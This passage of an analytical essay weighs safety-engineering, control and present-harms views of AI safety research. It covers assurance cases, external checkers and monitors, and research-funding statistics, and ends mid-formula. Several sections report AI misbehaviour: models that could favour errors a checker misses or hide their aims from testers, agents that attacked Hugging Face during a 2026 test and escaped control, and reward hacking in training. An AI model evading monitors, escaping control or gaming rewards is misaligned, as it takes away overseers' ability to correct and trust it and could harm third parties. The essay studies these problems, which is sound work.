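7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Assemble an assurance case for the whole.

Hazard analysis is the search for harmful circumstances. For MCAS, one hazard is that the software pushes the nose down during normal flight. Airliners must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so the engineers should have asked what MCAS would do if one sensor failed. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes an "egregious" example of a common kind of failure, because nobody dealt properly with that fault. Checking the requirements can also reveal new hazards. For instance, engineers who install a system to put out fires in the electronics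 bay must then consider what happens if that system fails.

Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that one failure cannot cause an accident. The original MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors and stay off if they disagree, and limited its power so that pilots can overcome it. Comparing the sensors is a simple form of external checking, since neither has to detect its own fault.

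An assurance case sets out why anyone should believe that all this is enough. A much simplified case for the revised MCAS might begin with this claim:

*A faulty sensor cannot make MCAS put the aircraft into a dangerous dive.*

The engineers could support this claim by arguing that the software stays off when the sensors disagree, and that pilots can still raise the nose if it acts wrongly. Their evidence might include an analysis of the code, tests with deliberately broken sensors and sessions in a flight simulator. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the main claim must be true. In later work, they also ask engineers to record every serious doubt and either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. One doubt is that ice could make both sensors give the same wrong reading.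 Comparing the sensors would not reveal the error, and safety would then depend on the pilots.

The aircraft industry provides the best evidence for the engineering view. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The verification methods are slow and expensive but quite elementary, mainly code reviews, testing and automated code analysis. The accidents came from errors in the requirements or in the assumptions behind them. This is encouraging for engineers who know exactly what a system must not do, but nobody has a complete list of such requirements for general-purpose AI.

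Testing alone cannot take the place of this process. Bloomfield and Rushby mention one failure in a billion hours as the sort of rate that extreme risks require. If failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is

*e^(−λt)*.

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Even with 10,000 machines, the test would take 34 years. Engineers avoid this problem by understanding how the system works, which lets them rule out whole classes of failure without waiting to see if they occur. For example, they know that a civil reactor will not explode like a nuclear bomb because its fuel contains too low a concentration of fissile material. They cannot make this kind of argument about a large neural network because nobody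 understands in detail how it produces its outputs.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Engineers can try to make an opaque component trustworthy, which is called "safe AI", or they can design the rest of the system so that the component's mistakes do no harm, which is called "safe use of AI". Rune Winther and Rune Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, prefer safe use in most cases. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), they give the example of a car that uses AI cruise control to keep its distance from the car ahead smoothly, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. A mistake by the AI would then cause an unpleasant jolt but not a crash.

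They also explain how to add AI to an industrial plant that already has an ordinary control program. A monitor watches the state of the plant and decides, many times over, whether the AI or the old program should be in charge next. If the plant has no separate safety system, the engineers have to establish three things:

- The monitor detects trouble before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old program can keep the plant safe once it takes over.
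- Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old program from doing its job.

The engineers do not need to know how the AI works. It can even keep learning while the plant is running, because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI behaves.

Under this arrangement, an erratic AI may trigger the safety system so often that the plant becomes useless. A monitor that checks the AI's commands may also reject one that is better than anything its rules allow, so the rules limit how well the AI can perform. A monitor that watches the plant instead gives the AI more freedom, but it works only if conditions change slowly enough for it to step in. A chemical tank may take minutes to overheat, while an AI agent can delete a database in a second. Winther and Fredriksen discuss only physical control systems, so they leave open how far their approach extends to such agents.

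Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, apply the same idea to language models. Developers train a model to suppress harmful and useless outputs, but the training is bound to miss some defects because there are an enormous number of them and each is rare. Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and want engineers to check the models from outside. In their longer paper, they compare developers' usual response to unsafe behaviour, which is to adjust the model itself, to a fox guarding a henhouse.

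They do not prove that alignment is intractable, and perfect alignment may be the wrong standard. Aviation engineers do not expect perfect sensors, but they still use good ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that improving models from within is "welcome and necessary", though not enough. The practical disagreement is about how to divide effort between the model and everything around it.

### What an external checker can achieve

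Suppose an AI component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and an independent checker misses 1 error in 100. An error gets through only if both fail, so the whole system fails once in

*1,000 × 100 = 100,000 uses*.

Neither the model nor the checker is impressive by itself, but together they are a hundred times safer than the model alone. External checking is attractive mainly because the two failure rates multiply. Making either part ten times more reliable makes the system ten times safer, so better models and better checkers are equally valuable.

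The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the component's. Suppose instead that a tenth of the errors are of a kind that the checker always misses, perhaps because developers trained both on the same misleading data. The checker still misses only 1 in 100 of the others. The failure rate is then

*0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109*,

or about 1 in 9,200. The system is nearly eleven times less safe than it seemed. In a service with a billion uses a day, the number of failures would rise from 10,000 a day to about 109,000.

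| Errors the checker always misses | Other errors it misses | System failures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| a tenth | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9,200 |
| a tenth | none | 1 in 10,000 |
| a hundredth | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 50,000 |

Once a tenth of the errors are shared, improving the checker in other respects hardly helps. Even if it caught all the errors that aren't shared, the system would fail once in 10,000 uses. Reducing the shared errors from a tenth to a hundredth cuts the system's failure rate by more than a factor of five. An engineer with a limited research budget should therefore often look for a checker that fails for different reasons rather than one with a better average score.

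Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot assume independence, and that it is very difficult to measure how much a diverse second component helps. The problem is worse for language models because the checker is often another language model. A financial analytics practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* treated AI "as a junior developer" and cross-checked its answers with several models. This probably catches many mistakes, but models trained on much the same text may agree on a wrong answer. Conventional checks are better where they exist. For example, an AI system might need hours to find a good railway timetable, but a short ordinary program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same track at the same time.

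The arithmetic also assumes that errors are accidental. If a model were trying to get past the checker, it would favour errors that the checker misses, and the failure rate could approach 1 in 1,000, the rate without a checker. Control research studies this case, so people who fear loss of control and engineers who distrust opaque components have good reason to want some of the same research.

### The research this view would fund

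Only the claim that AI is ordinary software implies that little new research is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby want funders to pay for checkers that work differently from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. They also want better hazard analysis, especially for harms that build up slowly, and research on how society can adapt to and recover from AI failures.

There is also a gap between what testers measure and what a company needs to know. If 50 people spend a week trying to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, and all of them fail, the company still doesn't know whether any of 50 million users will succeed next year. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI developers lack theories that would justify extrapolating from the test to those users, and that existing tests give very low confidence.

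Bloomfield and Rushby also criticize "guaranteed safe AI", one of the more mathematical approaches to AI safety. It would combine a formal specification of safety, a model of the world and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. They point out that this covers only three of the eight steps used for aircraft. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, checking the requirements or assembling an assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone parts.

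Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, wants AI safety to borrow institutions as well as methods from older safety fields. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation, and independent bodies that audit models and try to replicate companies' claims. She would also fund open-source tools for interpretability and for monitoring systems in use. She and a colleague had reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways of reducing harm, while very few dealt explicitly with extinction. She takes this as a sign that AI safety is developing much as earlier safety fields did.

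Gros and colleagues offer software engineers a list of twelve research problems. They expect machines to write most code eventually, people with no training to create software by describing it, and AI-written programs to run hospitals, banks and weapons. Their problems include:

| Problem | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Estimating uncertainty in generated code | a person needs to know which parts to inspect |
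| Summarising generated code faithfully | nobody will have time to read all of it |
| Recording where code came from | investigators need to know which tool wrote it and how anyone checked it |
| Generating code with verifiable promises | an operating system can enforce a promise not to touch certain files |
| Finding security flaws automatically | defenders can repair them, but attackers can use the same tools |
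| Discouraging overuse | people may trust a tool with work it cannot do safely |

They warn that code with a 99% chance of being right is likely to fail within hundreds of uses. If each of 100 programs has a 1% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The consequences of an error also matter, since a 10% chance of miscounting the files in a folder is much better than a 10% chance of deleting them. A program that summarises code should ideally be most reliable where the program that wrote the code tends to fail, so that the two don't share errors.

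Gros and colleagues think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they say that solving all twelve problems would not by itself solve alignment. They also say that some research, such as making code generators more accurate, should not automatically count as safety work. Correct code is safer than faulty code, but better generators also bring dangerously capable systems closer. They want safety's share of research to match the risk that would follow if the work on capabilities succeeded. They do not estimate that risk, so their principle does not yield a percentage.

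None of these proposals includes a target for safety's share of research. If funders adopted them, they would mainly change the kind of safety research they support. An engineer in Leveson's tradition would probably worry less about the total number of safety papers than about how few of them, in Silva and Oduro's count, drew on evidence from systems in use.

### Whether safety engineering is too narrow

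Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that AI developers can learn from safety engineering, but they object to defining AI safety as a branch of it. They call this definition the "Engineering Conception". They argue that it means more than "preventing harm" only if it requires researchers to use the distinctive methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

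Some critics think that defining safety as engineering and process would exclude work that already belongs to the field. Research on robustness and on detecting unfamiliar inputs would fit the definition easily, but other work would not. Philosophers ask whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power whatever its goals, and what it would mean for a machine to have the right values. Policy researchers have proposed licences for models trained with large amounts of computing power. This work could help prevent harm, even though it isn't recognisably engineering.

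Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second objection is that funders and politicians who accepted the engineering definition would neglect useful research because of its method and consult fewer non-engineers. AI companies could also claim to take safety seriously while ignoring theoretical or social research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are especially concerned about harm from autonomous AI agents, for which they see no precedent in traditional safety engineering. They want funders to judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent.

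These are good objections to a definition, but they apply less to the views discussed here. Leveson and Dobbe already include law, management and politics in system safety, so their version would not exclude social research. Bloomfield and Rushby do rule out much alignment research, but they do so because they expect it to fail, which is the kind of judgement of merit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask for. A better reply to Bloomfield and Rushby is that they may be wrong about alignment, and that a funder who is unsure should support both approaches.

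### The difficulty with general-purpose models

The hazards of an autopilot depend on the aircraft, which its engineers know, but the developers of a language model do not know whether people will use it to write advertisements, prescribe drugs or control a power station. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the first five of their eight steps hard to carry out, because all five depend on the system's environment and purpose. The next two are hard because nobody understands in enough detail how a learned model works.

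Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that checking has limits. An assistant that does any task a person could do at a computer has no obvious standard of correctness, and they summarise the usual one as "I know it when I see it". A checker can establish that an aircraft is within its altitude limits, but it is much less clear what it should look for in a business plan or a letter to a friend. Some harms involve no error, so a checker that looks only for mistakes would approve a correct explanation of how to make a biological weapon.

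Their solution is to study representative uses in detail and have the developers of each application carry out their own hazard analysis. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records can list what might go wrong, decide how much error it can tolerate and require a doctor to confirm each prescription. This is sensible advice for hospitals, but it protects less against people who use the model directly for purposes nobody analysed, or against an agent that can move from one task to another without approval.

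Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that fixes for today's systems will not scale to superintelligence. She replies that aviation safety also began with simple inspections and improved over decades as people learned from failures. But that kind of learning requires failures that people can survive and investigate, and those who fear catastrophe think the decisive failure might not allow either. The nuclear industry is a better precedent because its engineers also plan for events that have not happened, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing the same for AI, though they admit that it may be difficult to list enough of the possible events.

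They do not share the fear of catastrophe. In October 2025 they argued that current technology was a long way from real intelligence, and that the attention to speculative existential risks was a distraction that amounted to regulatory capture, with companies steering regulation to suit themselves. They worried more about the combination of people and "fairly good" AI, only slightly more capable than existing systems. Their case for external checks does not depend on this forecast. A more capable model would need better checks, although it might also be better at defeating them.

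They also set demanding standards, writing that existential threats, even at low probability, would require "massive assurance", and that careful engineering of everyday products does not scale up to critical ones. By those standards, nobody could now produce an acceptable assurance case for a general-purpose model that might pose such a threat. An aviation regulator would not let an aircraft carry passengers without an acceptable assurance case. Engineers who think catastrophe is possible and apply these standards consistently may therefore ask AI companies to wait, as many people who fear loss of control already do.

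## The case for ranking other problems above catastrophic risk

Computer scientists who want their field to put other problems first mostly rely on two arguments, which people often treat as one. The present-harms argument, which is about justice and evidence, is that AI already contributes to discrimination, surveillance and lost work, and that a focus on extinction draws attention and money away from the people affected. The normal-technology argument is a forecast that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, so people will have time to adapt.

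The two arguments are independent. Someone could put today's victims first while expecting superintelligence within five years, or expect AI to spread slowly while having little interest in discrimination.

### Harms that people already suffer

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Blake Richards, who studies AI and neuroscience at McGill University, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objected to that ranking in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, written with two Montreal colleagues. The four accept that a superintelligent system could in theory wipe out humanity, but consider it extremely unlikely.

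Richards and colleagues note that one species can drive another to extinction by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI cannot currently do any of these things by itself, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A system that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines already ran the mines, power stations, factories and ships it depended on. Building such an economy would take many visible steps. At each one, they argue, people could intervene or decide that the danger had become serious enough to deserve priority.

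Until then, they want effort to go to other problems. Governments can pass only so many laws, academics can study only so many questions, and funders have to choose. They point out that society spends little on preventing asteroid strikes, a known existential risk, because a strike is improbable and clean energy is more urgent. They think making extinction risk a top priority would take resources from work on privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions, the effects of AI on workers, and authoritarian governments' misuse of AI.

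They also claim that prioritising existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but not the reverse. Limited research time alone cannot establish this asymmetry, since an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on loss of control. The asymmetry has to come from the content of the work. Research on how chatbots manipulate people today could also help against a more capable manipulator, whereas guessing at the tactics of a superintelligence gives nobody a defence to use now. This argument is plausible for manipulation but less so for a model that hides its aims from testers, a problem that hardly arises with hiring software.

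One of their arguments has weakened. They suspected that most AI researchers did not really believe in the danger, because people who did would want to stop AI research or put it under strict government control. By 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had asked for the means to slow development, and some forecasters wanted a complete pause.

Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to end, and they call for safety and ethics research to be valued more. They accept that flawed AI of ordinary intelligence could kill millions of people, for instance if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. Their position therefore implies a small share of research for superintelligence and a larger share for AI safety broadly defined, including some work on preventing mass death. They don't suggest a figure for either share.

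### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro make the case about justice more directly. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, AI safety researchers repeat this mistake when they separate catastrophe from "bias".

Their evidence includes the safety frameworks in which AI companies state when a model has become dangerous enough to require action. These frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or the courts. Silva and Oduro mention NVIDIA and Cohere as partial exceptions. Yet researchers have documented such harms for years, including racial and gender gaps in the accuracy of face-analysis software,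 a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and hidden bias in language models against speakers of African American English.

Silva and Oduro used a language model to check whether the abstracts of the safety and ethics papers mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups. They found such mentions in 246 of 2,182 safety abstracts (11%) and 3,286 of 4,226 ethics abstracts (78%). The safety percentage barely changed as the field grew. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

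Part of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics was almost guaranteed. They also assigned studies of social bias in language models to ethics unless the main concern was the safety of advanced models. Their label for harm excluded catastrophic risk, so an abstract that warned of human extinction and mentioned no other harm would count as not mentioning harm to people. The 11% is best read as the share of safety abstracts that mention social harms such as discrimination.

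Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions partly determine how research on race is classified, and they offer three measures meant to avoid this problem. One is how often safety papers mention race, but this still depends on the definitions, because a paper on racial bias would usually have been classified as ethics. The other two avoid the problem better. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of the whole collection, and only 3 described the racial harm in safety terms.

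The most persuasive examples are studies of safety measures that cause harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave better, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. A filter that blocks harmless speech because of the speaker's dialect isn't working as intended. But researchers presented these results as ethics research, so developers who read only the safety literature could easily miss them.

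The percentage of abstracts that mention social harm also varies within safety research, from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for audits, though there were only 13 audit papers. A funder who shared Silva and Oduro's concerns could change what safety research does by funding audits and studies with the people affected, without changing safety's total share of research. Relabelling existing work on race as "safety" would raise that share without helping anyone, and Silva and Oduro warn against absorbing that work into safety on the field's present terms.

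### Whether safety research has crowded out ethics

Roytburg and Miller use the term "Distraction Argument" for the claim that a focus on existential risk diverts talent, money and attention from present harms. If this were true of published research, ethics research would probably have shrunk as safety research grew.

Ethics research has grown overall, from 318 of 6,946 accepted papers (4.6%) in 2020 to 1,213 of 20,160 (6.0%) in 2025, by Silva and Oduro's counts. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, or from 0.2% to 0.3% of the total. Safety and ethics both gained share, so the rest of the field fell from about 95% to 88% of papers, though part of that fall reflects the relabelling of robustness work.

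Ethics did worse at the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning, general AI and language processing, where safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by 1,255 to 836 in 2025. Silva and Oduro report that ethics "fell to 4.2%" of papers at these conferences, but they don't state the level it fell from. Their other counts imply a share of roughly 3% from 2020 to 2022 and about 5% in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 share was therefore lower than in the previous two years but higher than at the start of the decade.

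Safety and ethics researchers are also mostly different people. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-author links were between researchers in the same category, so safety probably didn't grow mainly by recruiting established ethics researchers.

Safety research may still have crowded out ethics research. Ethics might have reached 8% by 2025 if safety had not become fashionable, and a student who would once have studied fairness may have chosen to study attacks on chatbots. Richards and colleagues also worry at least as much about money, legislation and public attention, and paper counts are weak evidence about those. The counts do show that if ethics research lost anything, it was growth it might otherwise have had.

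People who put catastrophic risk first also have something to complain about. In six years, the ten conferences accepted 254 papers focused on race and 28 on the four subjects most directly related to catastrophe. Both numbers are tiny in a collection of 69,290 papers, and most of the growth in safety research has been on other subjects.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the normal-technology argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They define a normal technology as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and whose effects on society arrive gradually. Their definition includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

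Their mechanism has four stages. In invention, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. In innovation, companies turn it into products. In adoption, people and firms decide to use the products. In diffusion, use spreads through society as organisations, habits and laws change. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the later stages much, and they think most of the benefits and risks come from those stages.

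Safety slows innovation because developers cannot learn quickly by trial and error when mistakes have serious consequences. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed experience on real roads. In hospitals, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting something doctors already knew.

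Adoption is slow even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work before they gained much from it.

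Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment, arguing that a company would not let an AI system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. One objection is that a more capable system might pretend to be safe until it had enough power to stop. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, because testers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it.

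They would also rather limit a system's power than rely on it to behave well. Engineers can give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests is a poor main defence against misuse, because a model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user is advertising a product or stealing passwords. Email filters and secure browsers work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

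One argument for ranking other problems higher is that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show its true level to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. The uncertainty about AI is a reason to fund research on whether a catastrophe is possible, because the answer would be useful either way. That research may not settle the question as neatly, though, because AI models are redesigned every few months, and safe behaviour in today's models would be weak evidence about future ones.

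Narayanan and Kapoor reject the practice of multiplying a catastrophe's probability by the harm it would do, because they think estimates of the probability have no sound basis. They prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, whichever side is right about the risk. Their overall strategy is resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. But funders still have to set budgets, and those who give nothing to research on loss of control have in effect judged it less valuable than everything they do fund.

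They are more accommodating on research than on regulation. They call funding an area where compromise is healthy, and they want more money for research on risks, though they don't name a share. They object that safety research concentrates on what models could do and neglects what happens after release. For example, there is surprisingly little evidence on how criminals actually use AI, and the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports.

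If funders took this advice, the mix of safety research would change more than the amount. Some of the new work would not count as AI research. For example, a better system for screening orders of synthetic DNA would protect people against a biological attack whether or not the attacker had used AI, but research on it would probably appear in a biosecurity journal.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

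The original essay did not explain how slow adoption could protect anyone from criminals, who can use AI in attacks without first reorganising a business. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed this in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their forecast for jobs but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified exceptional government powers.

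Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that slow adoption is little evidence about the risk of misuse. That risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They pointed out that programs for finding security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and are freely available, yet they became standard tools for defenders. They wanted governments to pay for testing the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, which are less well defended than software companies. They also admitted that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on such investment.

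A harder case for the theory came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise mainly from deployment, but no customer had adopted these agents, and no organisation had gradually given them more responsibility. Slow diffusion does not protect against a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

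Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a 13,000-word essay in their newsletter. People in AI safety had mostly seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, while security specialists blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think both groups are partly right. Known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, they write, but controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs substantial investment. They want research on better control methods, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

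They remain "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities if it gets enough funding. They are two of the best-known critics of catastrophic forecasts, yet they count control research, one of the rarest subjects at the leading conferences, among their priorities. They now disagree with people who fear catastrophe less about whether to fund such research than about how much to rely on it and how much alignment research should accompany it.

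### How those who fear catastrophe reply

The bluntest reply is that extinction is worse than discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of people by a superior digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The strength of this reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and it does not address the complaint that the people who rank the harms seldom suffer from discrimination themselves.

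A more specific reply is that catastrophic risk gets less research than ethics. Silva and Oduro counted almost twice as many papers on ethics as on safety over the six years, and about 150 times as many as on the four catastrophic subjects. Someone who considers both kinds of harm serious could reasonably want the next research grant to go to the smaller field. But they counted only conference papers, and much work on catastrophic risk appears elsewhere.

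The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe also help only if people recognise them early enough to finish the necessary research. A catastrophe also doesn't require an AI system that can survive without people, because a system could do enormous damage through incompetence or indifference to its own survival, as Richards and colleagues accept in the case of nuclear weapons. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility of a swarm of agents attacking a bank or a hospital instead of Hugging Face. It says that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, but acknowledges that the incidents so far have done no significant damage. The incidents are therefore better evidence that agents can escape control than that an escape would be catastrophic.

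Critics of the normal-technology view question whether slow effects imply ordinary risks. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because stronger defences are even more valuable if AI is abnormal. In Mounk's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad that people were studying them.

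Many people who fear catastrophe, including Bengio and colleagues, reply that much of the work serves both aims. For example, the designers of the health algorithm that referred too few Black patients used the cost of care as a measure of illness, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. The algorithm predicted costs well but, like a reward-hacking robot, did the wrong thing because its designers had chosen the wrong objective. Research on finding such errors could help patients now and might help with much more capable systems later.

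Roytburg and Miller identify other overlaps. Ethics researchers want people to understand the decisions that affect them, and interpretability researchers want to know how a model reaches its outputs. Both groups need ways for people to supervise complicated systems. The two fields are also less divided than the co-author figures suggest. Among researchers with at least two papers in the collection, 51% used terms from both fields, although this does not prove that they share an aim.

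The overlap is limited, since research on containing an agent that is trying to escape does little to help job applicants whom a hiring program has wrongly rejected, and vice versa. A funder who cares about both problems still has to divide the money between them.

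## Whether failures of learned systems differ from software faults

Software engineers fix a fault by comparing what the program did with what it should have done, tracing the difference to particular instructions, changing them and checking the result. Developers can apply some of this routine to learned models, and they sometimes find the cause of a fault, but they have no dependable way to repair one behaviour without changing others. If the routine worked as well on models as it does on ordinary software, computer scientists could make AI safe mostly by being more diligent.

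### A fault in ordinary code

At midnight UTC on 1 January 2017, some website address lookups began to fail at Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for other organisations' websites. Graham-Cumming's *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* traces the failures to an assumption in the lookup program. The program chose a fast internal server and passed on its answer. It timed each server by subtracting the request time from the reply time, and the programmers had assumed that the result could never be negative.

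That night timekeepers added a leap second, and the computers' clocks went back by one second. Servers normally replied within a few milliseconds, so the change made some measured response times negative. The program averaged several measurements for each server, and when an average fell below zero, the function that chose between servers stopped with an error.

Engineers heard about the problem within 10 minutes and confirmed it after 34. They changed one character of code so that the program would discard its measurements if the clock went back. They tried the change on one machine, then in one data centre, then everywhere. The fault affected about 0.2% of lookups at its peak and was over in less than seven hours. Cloudflare then began checking the rest of its code for the same mistake.

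The repair was easy to trust because an engineer could read the changed line and see when it would take effect. As long as the clock runs forwards, the program does exactly what it did before.

### The same steps on a learned model

A harmless fault in ChatGPT makes a good comparison because OpenAI published how it searched for the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Later models mentioned goblins even more.

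The usual routine for fixing software faults is hard to apply here, even at the first step, because no specification sets how often a chatbot should mention goblins, and a single mention may be charming. The usual performance tests showed nothing wrong. OpenAI began to investigate because users found the model oddly familiar in conversation and a safety researcher had noticed the goblins.

OpenAI's staff had more success finding the cause of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff compared outputs from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Their careful debugging found a mistake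 in the training process, but they could not identify and correct the few numbers inside the model that contained the habit.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Developers gave the reward only when that personality was on, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs helped spread the habit. An instruction inside an "if" statement runs only when the condition is true, but a behaviour rewarded in one situation may also appear in others.

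OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. The filtering needed judgement because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool that suppressed mentions of goblins, and published a command for users who wanted to remove that instruction.

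| Step | Leap-second fault | Goblin fault |
|---|---|---|
| Say what should happen | return the right address | no agreed number of goblins |
| Notice the failure | within minutes | over several months |
| Find the cause | a false assumption in a known line | a reward used in training |
| Repair it | change one character | change rewards and data, and add an instruction |
| Check the repair | read the line, then try it on one machine | measure how the new model behaves |
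| Look for similar faults | search the code | search the training data for other odd words |

The comparison makes faults in ordinary software seem somewhat easier to locate than they are, since some faults in large programs come from interactions between parts rather than a single faulty line. The goblins also show that strange behaviour in a model can have an ordinary cause that people can find with patience. The larger difference is in repair. Retraining adjusts numbers that affect many behaviours at once, so developers have to test the model again to learn what else they have changed.

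### Whether AI is software at all

Manheim, in *AI Is Not Software* (2024), argues that people misunderstand AI when they think of it as software. Programmers write software as instructions, which determine how it fails. To make an AI model, developers choose a structure and some data, and an algorithm "grows" a model made of numbers that no person chose. Manheim compares the model to wedding photographs, which people take and edit with software but which are not software. Correcting the software's source code would not fix bad photographs.

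He also says that developers who want a model to behave differently train it further or change its instructions, rather than going back to its training data. This claim was too strong, at least for later practice, because OpenAI went back to the data to remove the goblins.

One reader replied in the comments that a model's numbers are data, and that a computer still needs software to use them. He agreed that a model has no faulty function for a programmer to patch, but concluded only that some common intuitions are not true of all software, so the disagreement is mostly about what the word "software" means.

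A reader made a more substantial objection from systems engineering. Like Winther and Fredriksen, he would surround a model with ordinary software that can hand control to a safer program, in his version when the model is not confident or the situation does not resemble its training data. He expected engineers to build such a framework for any risky use of AI. He found it hard to see how models could cause an existential catastrophe if they could not alter themselves or message each other to coordinate.

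Manheim answered that the same methods work for factories, where some components are people, and that this does not make people a kind of motor. He accepted the use of systems engineering but wanted engineers to treat AI as a different kind of component with its own ways of failing.

By this point they agreed about most things. They still disagree about whether the surrounding software can detect the failures that matter. The speech recognisers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* assigned high confidence to their wrong transcriptions, so a confidence check would have passed them. They also disagree about whether companies will build the framework, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on that.

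### What a clean test record proves

If developers cannot read a model to see what it will do, they have to rely more on testing. The reasoning that gave 3 billion failure-free hours for the most extreme risks also applies to separate trials. If a model fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials is the one that solves

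*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.

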